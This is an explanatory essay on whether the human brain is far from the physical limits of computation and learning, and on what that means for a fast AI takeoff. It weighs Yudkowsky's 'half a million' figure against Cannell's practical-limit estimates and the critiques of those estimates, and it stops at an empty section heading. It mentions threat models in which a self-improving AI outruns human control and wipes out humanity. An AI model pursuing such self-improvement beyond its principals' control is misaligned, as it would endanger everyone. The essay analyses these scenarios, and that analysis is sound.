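# Is the brain inefficient, and does fast AI takeoff depend on it?

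## What does the claim that brains are inefficient say?

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond any human's. A fast takeoff would last between a few days and about a year. People who expect one usually do so because a capable enough AI could do AI research itself. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and he called the result an intelligence explosion. How far this process could go depends partly on how much room there is for improvement above the human level. According to one old argument, there is plenty, because natural selection made the brain out of slow cells that spend a good deal of energy on every signal, and an engineer could do far better. The brain-inefficiency premise is the claim that the human brain falls far short of what is achievable on measures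 that affect how much intelligence a dollar buys.

The best-known proponent of the premise that the brain is inefficient is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would by default wipe out humanity. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (April 2023), the engineer Jacob Cannell, an opponent of the premise, listed what he called the "key background assumptions/claims" behind Yudkowsky's forecast. The first two are that the brain is inefficient as hardware and that the mind is inefficient as software, a "kludgy mess of spaghetti-code". The third is that both could be improved enormously, above all through nanotechnology. A further item, that AI minds would be alien to ours, concerns what an AI would want, not how fast it could improve. Cannell wrote that if the brain is efficient as both hardware and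 software, an AI that rewrites its own code has little or no room to improve itself.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that none of the items about efficiency struck him as an assumption. He thought the item on room for improvement repeated the one on hardware, and the item on mental software misdescribed at least his own beliefs. But his main objection was that efficiency is irrelevant, because a superintelligence could outdo people by building a brain the size of a factory or running at a much higher clock speed. Whether the claims are mere assumptions depends on the evidence for them, which is a separate question from whether the argument needs them. To judge either objection, we need to know what Yudkowsky had actually claimed, and his wording shifted over thirteen years.

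### Yudkowsky's versions, 2008 to 2021

Yudkowsky put numbers on the premise in December 2008, during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to speed up the whole economy without any single system getting far ahead. The debate is collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, where "foom" is a nickname for a very fast takeoff. Yudkowsky wrote that neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors and transmit their spikes at less than a millionth of the speed of light. He added that each operation at a synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, gives off around a million times the heat that thermodynamics requires for a one-bit operation at room temperature. He inferred that it ought to be physically possible to run a brain a million times faster without shrinking it or cooling it. This inference depends largely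 on the heat figure, because if each operation released a millionth of the heat, the brain could perform a million times as many per second without getting hotter.

He then wrote that there was no reason to think the brain's software was any closer to the limits of the possible than its hardware. This step is weaker than it looks, because it shifts the burden of proof without supplying evidence. Wasteful cells could still run an excellent learning procedure, and natural selection may well have optimized the hardware and software to different degrees. Readers also questioned the hardware comparison at the time. One objected in the comments on the post, *True Sources of Disagreement*, that comparing spike rates with clock speeds leaves out memory, because a neuron stores what it needs locally, while a processor often has to fetch it from another chip.

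Yudkowsky (2013) added evidence about software in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report on whether an AI's improvements to itself would make further improvements possible. He claimed "great visible headroom" above human intelligence, where headroom is the distance between a system's present efficiency and some limit. Most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, although by a crude estimate the brain performs 10^16 operations per second. The chess program Deep Rybka 3.0 played far better than Garry Kasparov on 2.8 billion operations per second, and the estimate for the brain is about three and a half million times higher.

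Such examples may prove little. Human ancestors didn't need to multiply three-digit numbers, and Yudkowsky himself noted that being bad at multiplication doesn't limit how efficient we can be at other things. Cannell argues that board games are far too small to use most of the capacity of a network as large as the brain. Yudkowsky also concedes, in a footnote to the 2013 report, that no single study shows the mind's design to be incredibly bad along many dimensions, and he describes that conclusion as an impression gained from long familiarity with the field. The brain's inefficiency was only one of several reasons he gave for expecting fast takeoff, and he rested only "some amount" of his confidence on it. His first reason was that the fossil record of human ancestors shows no sign of each further gain in intelligence taking evolution longer than the last.

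The passage that Cannell attacked comes from a later essay with a different purpose, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the background. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, had asked its analyst Ajeya Cotra to estimate when AI would bring a change as great as the Industrial Revolution, and she used the brain as a yardstick. A colleague had estimated that the brain performs between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP (arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part) per second. Cotra settled on 10^16 for a human-level AI, ten times a central figure of 10^15 for the brain, so her working assumption was that engineers would do slightly less well than evolution had.

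Yudkowsky thought the yardstick worthless, because a designed mind might need vastly less computation than a brain. He argued that a builder who can run a billion sequential operations per second will need fewer operations in total than one who gets only a hundred steps. He also argued that the brain is physically inefficient. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, may be close to 100% efficient, but it is more than 1.5 billion years old and every living thing's metabolism depends on it. Brains are newer, and they have to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of nerve fibre before it can fire again. He estimated that this makes the brain about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows at its operating temperature. Half a million is close to "six orders of magnitude", and both sides have since referred to the claim by that phrase. He added, as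 he had in 2008, that the brain's software would not reach even 1% of the theoretical maximum efficiency.

Yudkowsky concluded that a much more efficient mind is possible in principle. That possibility is enough to cast doubt on forecasts based on the brain's computation, but a fast takeoff also requires someone or something to find the better design quickly.

*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a follow-up essay by Cannell (2023), distinguishes two readings of the claim that the brain is half a million times less efficient, depending on what the brain is compared with. Yudkowsky may have meant that the brain lies six orders of magnitude inside the Pareto frontier, the set of designs that nobody can improve on one measure without making them worse on another. For example, the maker of a car on the frontier might be able to make it safer by adding weight, but it would then burn more fuel.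 If the brain is that far inside the frontier, a designer could cut its energy use a millionfold and keep its size, speed and reliability. Or Yudkowsky may have meant only that the brain is that far from the limit for ideal reversible computers, which avoid erasing information and so escape the usual minimum of heat. Cannell thinks he meant the frontier and was wrong. If he meant reversible computers, Cannell says, the two of them agree, but the argument for doom is weaker, because being far from that limit doesn't make the brain a bad design, just as being far slower than light doesn't make a car a bad one.

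Neither reading fits Yudkowsky's 2008 text very well. He explicitly set aside reversible computing and compared one synaptic operation with one operation on a single bit. The natural benchmark for that comparison is the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit must release. Against that benchmark, the figure measures waste only if a synaptic operation does no more computation than an operation on one bit. Cannell disputes this, arguing that synapses perform a kind of calculation that needs more energy. In a 2023 reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil deliberately disputes only Cannell's thermodynamics.

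### Why the distance to the limit seems to matter

The link from brains to takeoff is clearest in an earlier essay by Cannell, *Brain Efficiency* (2022). If the brain is six orders of magnitude below the practical limit, meaning the best efficiency that a stated kind of technology can reach, then an AI that has just matched the brain's efficiency can still improve a millionfold, or about twenty doublings. Cannell estimated that this would take perhaps two decades of hardware progress at current rates, which implies about a year per doubling. An intelligence explosion could compress those two decades into a much shorter time, producing a fast takeoff. But if the brain is already near the limit, engineers will have used up most of the available improvement by the time they match it, and any further progress has to be slow.

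How efficient brains are also affects when to expect human-level AI. If they are efficient, it becomes feasible only near the end of Moore's law, the long trend toward smaller and cheaper transistors, but if they are very inefficient, it probably comes well before chip progress slows.

The argument has a gap in the phrase "drawn level with the brain", because an AI can match a person's abilities without matching the brain's efficiency. One commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* pointed out that if a server did what a person does on 1,000 times the brain's power, its electricity would still cost less than the minimum wage. Even if the brain were exactly at the limit of efficiency, that server could still become 1,000 times more efficient. So an efficient brain limits what comes after human-level AI only if human-level AI has to be about as efficient as a brain.

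### Four claims and a formula

It helps to take the premise apart. In the role that Cannell gives it, it contains at least these claims:

1. The brain is far from the physical limits on computing.
2. A designed system could learn much more efficiently than the brain does.
3. AI can reach these gains soon after it reaches human level.
4. The gains would make capability much cheaper.

People can and do accept some of these claims while rejecting others. Cannell grants that the brain is far from the limits for ideal reversible machines, but denies that anyone will build such machines in time to matter. Habryka thinks AI can far surpass us even if its chips never improve on our neurons.

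A formula in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* shows where each claim enters. In its simplest form it is

intelligence = (intelligence per FLOP) × (FLOP per dollar) × dollars.

Better algorithms and better learning raise intelligence per FLOP, better chips raise FLOP per dollar, and a bigger budget raises the number of dollars spent. These three factors multiply, so a hundredfold gain in each would raise their product by six orders of magnitude. Cannell takes the smaller of this product and a second one that uses joules in place of dollars. Energy efficiency therefore limits an AI directly only when energy runs out before money does. Otherwise it matters only insofar as it lowers the price of a FLOP.

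Habryka's factory-sized brain is an increase in the last factor, dollars. Cannell replies that this factor cannot grow much in days or weeks, because new chips take months or years to arrive and an AI cannot rent or steal a supercomputer thousands of times larger than any that exists. Growth over so short a period has to come from efficiency, which is why he thinks Yudkowsky's argument depends on it. The argument depends on efficiency less over longer periods.

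As it stands, the formula is true because its terms cancel, so it predicts nothing. It also treats intelligence as a quantity. Cannell proposes measuring it as the mutual information between an agent's possible actions now and the observable states of the world later, which is roughly how much the agent's choices determine the future. This definition is exact in theory, but calculating it for one person would require a model of everything the person might do and everything that would follow. In practice, people use test scores or the price of getting a given job done instead.

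Checking any of the four claims requires a defined measure, a measured value, a stated limit and a link from the measure to capability. For the claim about physics, the measure might be joules per synaptic operation. We also have to specify which limit we mean, because the Landauer limit, the reversible limit and the practical limit for silicon are far apart. The link is the number of such operations that thinking requires, and the estimates for the brain that Cotra drew on already span a factor of ten thousand.

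A claim about learning efficiency must specify whether it means getting more skill from the same data or from the same computation, because the answers can differ enormously. Cannell guesses that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, trained on the equivalent of 1,000 human lifetimes of experience, but his estimate of its training computation falls at the upper end of his range for a single brain growing up. Physics has no counterpart to the Landauer limit for learning, so to test whether brains learn inefficiently, someone has to derive a bound on what any learner could do or build a better learner.

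We can't tell from physical limits whether the gains would come soon. In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, the AI finds large improvements using computing power that it already has or can rent at short notice, without new chip factories. Cannell cites video games as evidence against such gains. He argues that programmers got about as much as anyone could out of each new generation of hardware within a few years, and that no engineer, however clever, could run a modern game engine on an Atari 2600.

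The claim about resource use requires measuring the resources used for a specific task, and the choice of task can decide the answer. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* recalled an earlier exchange about birds and jet aircraft. A bird may well fly further per calorie, but a jet has a higher top speed and carries more passengers.

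## How far is the brain from the physical minimum of energy?

Yudkowsky's "half a million" is the energy the brain uses per operation divided by the minimum that physics allows. Physicists have derived that minimum and confirmed it in the laboratory. The brain's energy per operation is harder to determine. We know the brain uses about 20 watts in total, but there is no agreed way to count its operations.

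### The least heat for erasing a bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing information must release heat. Entropy measures how many states a system could be in. A memory that holds one bit, and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, has an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin). Erasing the bit sets the memory to 0, whatever it held before. Only one state is then possible, so the entropy falls to k ln 1, which is zero.

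Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least the k ln 2 that the memory has lost. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at absolute temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. Hence Q/T must be at least k ln 2, or

Q ≥ kT ln 2.

Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), notes from interviews with a physicist at NTT Research, describes temperature as the exchange rate between energy and entropy. Riedel said the relevant temperature for the brain is essentially that of the skull and blood, since the brain can only get rid of entropy through them. At 310 kelvin, the limit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, or 0.0185 electronvolts, roughly a hundredth of the energy of a visible-light photon.

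The first direct test came half a century later, in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues, 2012). The experimenters held a glass bead two micrometres across in a laser beam that switched between two points 10,000 times a second, so the bead behaved as if it sat in one of two wells separated by a barrier. The left well represented 0 and the right well 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier, pushed the bead toward the right and raised the barrier again, so that the bead nearly always ended on the right wherever it had started. They calculated the heat released from the bead's filmed path and the force on it, typically averaging over more than 600 cycles. Fast erasures released more heat than the limit of kT ln 2, but the average fell to the limit as the experimenters slowed the push to tens of seconds.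 Some single runs released less because the surrounding water jostles the bead at random, but the average did not fall below the limit.

Other groups have since repeated the test on different kinds of memory. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) used tiny magnets, which are closer to a practical device than a bead in water. *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature* (2016) found good agreement in a micromechanical system, and the review *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a test on a single atom. The same review covers an experiment in which charge moved across a resistor without any loss of information and produced far less heat than kT ln 2, an effect that reversible computers would rely on.

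Physicists disagree about how much energy reversible computing could save. David Wolpert, of the Santa Fe Institute, argued in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020) that a reversible computer has to store enough information to undo its work, and that erasing this information before the next job cancels the energy saving. Riedel was sceptical of objections of this kind because he thought a reversible computer can undo its intermediate steps, and the inputs and outputs it does have to erase are usually tiny by comparison. Neither suggested that the brain computes reversibly.

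### Where the brain's 20 watts go

A neuron works somewhat like a rechargeable battery. It keeps sodium ions mostly outside and potassium ions mostly inside, which maintains a voltage across its membrane. During a spike (an action potential), channels open, sodium rushes in and potassium flows out. At a synapse, the spike releases a chemical transmitter, which opens channels in the next cell and lets more ions through. Pumps that run on ATP, the cell's fuel, then move the ions back. Most of the energy that neurons use for signalling goes into this pumping.

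Researchers can't measure the energy use of each process separately, so they estimate how many ATP molecules one spike or one synaptic current requires, then multiply by how often it happens. David Attwell and Simon Laughlin did this in 2001 for rat grey matter, assuming that neurons fire four times a second. According to the review *Synapses*, they assigned 47% of the energy to spikes, 34% to currents in the receiving cells, 13% to maintaining the resting voltage, and 6% to recycling transmitter and handling calcium on the sending side.

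Attwell and Laughlin's estimate of total energy use has held up better than their breakdown of it. They based the energy of a spike on the squid giant axon, which wastes far more than mammalian axons do because its sodium and potassium channels are open together for longer and much of the flow cancels out. They also assumed too low a chance that an arriving spike releases transmitter, which, according to *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, probably explains why they ranked spikes above synapses. A later budget by Julia Harris and colleagues, as reported in *The Energy Homeostasis Principle*, attributes 22% of signalling energy to spikes, 20% to the resting voltage and about 50% to the currents in receiving cells. Signalling takes nearly three quarters of the grey matter's energy, and the rest goes to upkeep, such as making proteins and fats and moving parts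 of the cell around.

According to the review *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, the sodium that enters a neuron during a spike is only 25% above the theoretical minimum for producing one. Yet a single spike still uses about 1.2 × 10^8 ATP molecules in the rodent energy budget that *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* cites. One ATP releases roughly 20 kT, so a spike uses more than three billion times the Landauer limit. This gap is so much larger because the Landauer limit depends only on temperature, whereas the minimum for sodium entry assumes the neuron's existing membrane and ions.

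### What the brain uses per bit

An energy budget gives joules per spike or per synapse. The physical limit is in joules per bit, so to compare them we have to measure information as well as energy.

Laughlin and two colleagues made the first such estimate in 1998. They found that passing one bit through a chemical synapse in the blowfly's visual system takes about 10,000 ATP molecules. Karbowski (2024) still uses this result in *Information thermodynamics* and converts it to about 10^5 kT, or about 140,000 times the Landauer limit. He puts the energy needed to store a bit by changing a synapse's strength at about 5 × 10^6 kT, or about seven million times the limit.

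The energy a cell uses per bit varies with light level. Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007), in *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, recorded from light-sensitive cells in the intact retinas of four fly species, measured how many bits per second each cell transmitted, and estimated the ATP it used. Holding its voltage in the dark took about 20% of a cell's maximum energy consumption. In brighter light the cell transmitted more bits, which spread this fixed consumption over more bits and brought the energy per bit closer to the physical minimum.

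Levy and Calvert (2021) give the most careful accounting for the human cortex in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*. They separated the energy a neuron needs to combine its inputs, which they call computation, from the energy needed to send the results over long distances. Computation took 0.1 watts and communication took 3.5 watts. Much of the brain's remaining power goes to regions outside the cortex and to upkeep, and some turns to heat when cells convert glucose into ATP. These figures depend on the accounting method. Levy and Calvert's first preprint, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), put computation at twice as much and communication at a little over 20 times computation.

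Even counting only 0.1 watts of the brain's power, Levy and Calvert found that a neuron's computation uses 10^8 times the minimum possible energy per bit. The ratio is so large because they divide by the information in the neuron's output, which is only a handful of bits per second, and a neuron combines some 2,000 synaptic inputs each time it fires.

### Where "half a million" comes from

Yudkowsky's comparison was cruder. To reconstruct it, we can divide 20 watts by the number of synaptic operations per second, and then divide the result by 3 × 10^-21 joules.

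| Synaptic operations per second | Energy per operation | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2 × 10^-13 J | about 70 million |
| 10^15 | 2 × 10^-14 J | about 7 million |
| 10^16 | 2 × 10^-15 J | about 700,000 |

A ratio of exactly half a million needs 1.3 × 10^16 operations per second. That is close to the 10^16 that Yudkowsky used as a crude estimate for the brain in 2013, so he may well have started from that number.

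But 10^16 synaptic events per second is probably too many. The brain has around 10^14 synapses. If each received four spikes a second, the rate in the rat budgets, there would be 4 × 10^14 events per second, and each would give off about 17 million times the limit. Yudkowsky's figure of half a million is therefore probably too low if it refers to synaptic events. To get to 10^16, we would have to count each event as 25 operations. That may be reasonable, since a synapse arguably does more than flip a bit, but the half million would then compare the heat from one of those operations, rather than from a whole synaptic event, with the heat from one erasure.

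The choice of energy matters as much as the choice of count. Dividing all 20 watts among the synapses includes the energy used for upkeep and for sending spikes along axons. If we divide only the 0.1 watts that Levy and Calvert assign to computation among 10^14 events per second, each event uses about 340,000 times the limit. This happens to be near Yudkowsky's figure again, but for a different reason.

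A separate estimate falls between these. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) divided the measured glucose use of primate cortex by synapse density and obtained 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules per synapse per second. At 20 kT per ATP, a synapse uses about 4 to 8 million times the limit each second. If it handles one event per second, that is also the ratio per event, and if it handles four, the ratio per event is a quarter of that.

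### Is a synaptic event one erased bit?

These ratios for synaptic events assume that one event does the work of one bit erasure, which Cannell disputes. If a digital machine would have to erase 100 bits to do the same work, the minimum energy for the event is 100 times higher and the ratio 100 times lower. But if thousands of events produce only a few bits of output, most contribute far less than one bit each, and the ratio is higher.

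Landauer's bound may not apply to a synaptic event at all. According to *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (2025), the bound governs the erasure of stable stored states and doesn't directly constrain a continuous analogue process. The paper analyses an idealized physical network that settles into its answer, and finds that producing the answer requires no work if the network settles slowly enough. Only writing the network's parameters necessarily uses energy, a few kT for each. On that view, the minimum energy for a synaptic signal could be zero, and the ratio of the energy actually used to that minimum would be meaningless.

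Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014), in *Neural Computation at the Thermal Limit*, argue that the bound does apply to a real neuron, because it accumulates charge from its inputs and then erases the total when it fires and resets. They used the membrane's capacitance to estimate that raising the voltage by 16 millivolts, from rest to the firing threshold, takes about 2.7 × 10^-13 joules. If each spike carries six bits, that is 17 million times the limit per bit, or more than a billion times when inhibition and leakage are included.

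They found this "disconcerting", since they expected evolution to have made neurons energy-efficient, and they responded by redefining computation. Under their new definition, getting the signal from the synapses to the place where the spike starts is communication, which uses 99.998% of the energy. Computation is only the summing of activated sodium channels there. The last step before the threshold then uses close to kT ln 2 per bit. To support the new boundary, they compare the signal from each input with thermal noise. About 5,000 inputs together raise the voltage by 16 millivolts, so each contributes roughly 3 microvolts, while random thermal noise on the same membrane is about 4 microvolts. They have shown that one step may be near the limit, but the brain can't perform that step without all the others, and a neuron uses the same energy to produce a spike under either definition.

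Other researchers conclude that the whole cortex or brain runs close to the limit because they count far more operations. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) treats the movement of a single proton in the voltage sensor of an ion channel as a logical operation. This gives more than 1.2 × 10^21 operations per second for the cortex, which would require 3.6 watts at the Landauer limit. The energy figure is plausible, but the argument holds only if each movement does separate, useful computing. A neuron opens huge numbers of channels together to produce one spike, so most of those openings look like parts of a single operation.

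Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They simulated small groups of neurons, found that slightly different starting conditions led to different patterns of activity, and proposed that the brain uses these patterns to store and process information. From this architecture they derive 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s for the whole brain. They assume that each FLOP erases 128 bits, which gives a minimum power of 2.37 watts. They estimate that the brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication, which would make it 79% efficient, or 1.26 times the limit. The work has since appeared in *National Science Review*, and Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Achieves 79% Energy Efficiency* reported it as showing that the brain operates near the thermodynamic limit.

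That report is far too confident. The 3 watts is a reasonable estimate, but nobody has observed the 6 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That rate is the most the brain could do if the proposed architecture were right, and Ma and Guo treat the resulting high efficiency as evidence for the architecture. But any model that assumes enough operations will come out near the limit. Landauer's principle can rule out a model that needs more energy than the brain has, but only just fitting within that energy is not evidence that a model is right.

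A more general remedy would be to state the conventions first. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) argues that comparisons of bits per joule are meaningful only if the researcher specifies where the system ends, how finely to distinguish its states, when it resets and which energy uses to count. Hardly any of the figures in the dispute between Cannell and Yudkowsky come with all four details.

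### What three physicists thought

In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, asked physicists this question because he wanted an upper bound on the computation needed to match the brain. One of his four approaches, the "limit method", used Landauer's principle. Under this principle, a 20-watt brain can perform at most about 10^22 bit erasures per second. If matching the brain takes no more than one FLOP per erasure, 10^22 FLOP/s should be enough.

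Riedel, Wolpert and Jared Kaplan, then a professor at Johns Hopkins University, all accepted this as a rough ceiling and expected the brain to be far below it. Kaplan, the most emphatic of the three, compared the method to bounding the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election by the population of the world (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020*, 2020). He thought that most of the brain's computation is visible as information passing between synapses, and that it could get near the limit only if something very different were true, such as a great deal of hidden computing inside each neuron. He found this implausible because neurons are much alike across species, including simple animals that have very few of them. He also doubted that the brain saves energy by avoiding erasure, because neurons make their signals large to overcome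 noise and transmitter spreads by diffusion, and neither process is thermodynamically reversible.

Riedel thought it "very unlikely" that the brain's computation is anywhere near the limit. He pointed out that much of a cell's activity produces entropy without computing anything, and that some biological systems use chemical gradients of billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. Engineers can build a special device that gets close to the limit, as the bead experiment shows, but they have never managed it with a useful, scalable computer, and he saw no strong reason to think evolution had.

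Wolpert was more cautious about the method, which he considered a fair back-of-the-envelope calculation. He thought a rigorous version would take a large research project, because the brain constantly receives new inputs, runs many computations at once and has more than one heat bath. For comparison, ribosomes, which assemble proteins from genetic instructions, perform their computation at only about 100 times the Landauer limit, according to a paper he co-wrote. He expected neurons to be much less efficient than ribosomes, but said he didn't know.

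None of the three had measured a brain, so their agreement is informed judgment, but it fits the measurements. Counting synaptic events, or the bits that neurons pass on, puts the brain between a hundred thousand and a billion times above the Landauer limit. It comes close to the limit only in models with vastly more hidden operations. Yudkowsky was right that the distance is very large. His figure of half a million falls in that range, but it holds only if the brain performs about 10^16 operations per second and each counts as one erased bit.

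## Do noise, wiring and analogue signals bring the practical limit close to the brain?

The brain uses far more energy than the Landauer limit requires, but Cannell thinks this tells us little about machines that anyone could build soon. In *Brain Efficiency* he estimated a practical limit, the least power a brain-sized computer could use to do the brain's work if engineers built it from ordinary parts that erase information as they go. He estimated 0.1 to 1 watt for the wiring and the same for the synapses, or 0.2 to 2 watts in total. He puts the brain's actual consumption at about 10 watts, so by his figures the brain uses 5 to 50 times the minimum. With the more usual figure of 20 watts, it uses 10 to 100 times the minimum.

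A fiftyfold improvement would be useful to engineers, but it is far smaller than a half-million-fold one. Cannell gets the smaller number by adding the energy needed to protect bits from noise, send signals along wires and multiply with some precision at synapses, all of which the Landauer limit leaves out. Critics disputed all three additions, and some of the replies succeed more than others.

### The energy of a reliable bit

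A computer stores a bit by holding something, such as an electric charge, in one of two states with an energy barrier between them. Heat jostles everything at the atomic scale, so if the barrier is low, the bit flips by accident. Raising the barrier makes these errors exponentially rarer. By Cannell's figures, a switch that uses 0.02 electronvolts, about the Landauer limit, ends up in the wrong state 49% of the time, which makes it useless. At 0.1 electronvolts, the error rate is about 1%. At 1 electronvolt, a graphics chip (GPU) made of single-electron transistors would make about two errors a month. Ordinary circuits turn all of this energy into heat when they overwrite the bit, so Cannell counts about 1 electronvolt for each reliable bit, some 50 times the Landauer limit.

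DaemonicSigil objected in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that a machine can recover most of the energy that represents a bit. Cannell had cited a paper by Michael Frank, who researches reversible computing. Frank assumes in one section that the machine loses all of the bit's energy, but explains in the next that the machine can recover part of it. Only kT ln 2 then has to become heat, however reliable the bit is. Cannell answered that Frank's later section is about hypothetical reversible machines, and that no conventional computer recovers the energy. He added that erasing a bit using only kT ln 2 of energy either takes unlimited time or has a 50% error rate.

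DaemonicSigil then worked through the mathematics and reported, in the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, that energy on the order of kT is enough to erase a bit with high reliability. The 2012 bead experiment also supports this, because its erasures were reliable and the heat still fell to the Landauer limit. But the heat fell that far only when each erasure took tens of seconds, which gives some support to Cannell's point about time.

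DaemonicSigil agrees with Cannell that a bit takes about 1 electronvolt of energy with current technology. Cannell's first step therefore holds for conventional chips, but it isn't a law of physics.

### Losses in the wires

Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiny computers, or tiles, each of which copies its neighbour's bit and erases its own previous one. He makes each tile about a nanometre long, which is the wavelength of an electron with 1 electronvolt of energy. Moving a bit then takes about 1 electronvolt per nanometre, or roughly 100 femtojoules per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules). He allows that lower voltages and elaborate error correction could reduce this to 10 femtojoules per millimetre. For the brain, he assumes that the average axon or dendrite carries 10 bits a second. His minimum of 1 watt then implies about a million kilometres of wiring, and accepting less reliable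 signals lowers the minimum to 0.1 watts.

He defends the tiles by imagining the wire divided into shorter and shorter pieces. A wire has to deliver about 1 electronvolt to the device at its far end. If we cut the wire in half, the first half has to deliver 1 electronvolt to the second, for a total of 2. We can keep halving the pieces until they are as short as an electron's wavelength.

DaemonicSigil replied that thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever stops it can recover the energy that set it moving. This is correct, but it leaves open whether a copper wire can do anything similar.

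The physicist Steven Byrnes gave a more damaging reply in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), because he explained the losses in real wires without using the Landauer limit. A wire and the metal around it act as a capacitor. To change the wire's voltage, the chip has to charge or discharge this capacitor, and the energy lost rises with the square of the voltage. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to carry a signal well above the noise. Chip designers use the higher voltage for both because it is much easier, so the wires run at roughly a thousand times the voltage they need and lose roughly a million times the energy.

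Byrnes also rejects the division into tiles. On a chip wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises everywhere at practically the same moment, so the whole wire is one bit. Copying a bit releases heat because it reduces the number of possible states. Two neighbouring bits could be 00, 01, 10 or 11 before the copy, but only 00 or 11 after it. Neighbouring pieces of a wire always hold the same value, so no states disappear.

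Cannell's best evidence for his rule was that, by his account, it gave him roughly the right values for real wires before he had looked them up. Byrnes accepts that the numbers are close but thinks this is a coincidence, since the capacitor formula happens to give a similar result at 500 millivolts. At lower voltages, Byrnes expects the losses to fall sharply, but Cannell doesn't. Cannell said he would change his mind immediately if someone found an ordinary wire with measured losses of less than about 2 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

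The commenter spxtr, who works in nanoelectronics, calculated the energy lost in a commercial coaxial cable, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reproduces the calculation. A 1-watt signal at 5 gigahertz loses about nine tenths of its power as heat over 100 metres of this cable. The remaining signal is far enough above the thermal noise that, by Claude Shannon's formula for channel capacity, the cable could carry 160 billion bits a second. The loss is therefore 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, a fortieth of the level Cannell had named.

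Ege Erdil, who had suggested testing the rule on a cable, pointed out that the loss per bit keeps falling as the signal gets weaker. With a very weak signal, the loss per bit over the 100 metres approaches about ten times the Landauer limit. The rule of 1 electronvolt per nanometre would put it at 100 billion electronvolts.

Cannell objected that real cable links use 1 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. According to spxtr, those ratings include the electronics at both ends. The cable figure is calculated from the manufacturer's attenuation data, not measured on a working link, so strictly it doesn't meet Cannell's challenge. It does show that standard physics allows much lower losses than his rule does.

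Another commenter looked up the papers by the engineers Cavin and Zhirnov from which Cannell had taken the tiles. Cavin and Zhirnov had used tiles as a simplification for an imaginary chip whose switches are packed as tightly as possible and where each switch has to pass its output to about four others. The energy is used to make those copies of the output. For long wires, they use the same capacitor formula as Byrnes.

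Cannell later called his use of the word "fundamental" regrettable. He said he had meant a trade-off in which wires can be much more efficient if they are bigger or slower, but a brain or a chip needs a great many thin ones. As evidence, he compares axons with copper. The thinnest axons use about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, and axons insulated with myelin use about 5, which is close to the figures for copper wires on chips and for coaxial cable. Evolution and engineers worked with unrelated materials, so Cannell doubts that they arrived at similar energy use by chance.

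This is a better argument than the tiles, but it doesn't explain the similarity. A spike and a signal on a chip both have to be strong enough to work a switch at the other end, which for the spike is an ion channel. That shared requirement might explain much of the similarity, and engineers may be able to get around it. Byrnes lists several ways, including microscopic voltage converters in front of each transistor and mechanical switches that respond to a much lower voltage. He thinks at least some of them are physically sound, but he isn't "holding [his] breath" for any of them to reach commercial chips. Cannell's 0.1 to 1 watt is therefore a reasonable guess at the power the brain's signalling needs with the present kind of wiring, but it isn't a lower limit for other kinds.

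Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced a prize contest in April 2023, offering $250 for serious checks of Cannell's technical claims. He said he could not assess the physics and would judge only whether an entry moved the debate forward, not who was right. More than 100 comments followed. In July he awarded $150 each to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil and Erdil, with Cannell contributing some of the money, and praised spxtr's cable example. He had once been sympathetic enough to Cannell's view to give a talk on it, but the debate made him much more sceptical. He wrote that the tile model "seems likely invalid" and at the very least needed to be stated more explicitly and peer reviewed. He still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible and important.

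### Multiplying with a synapse

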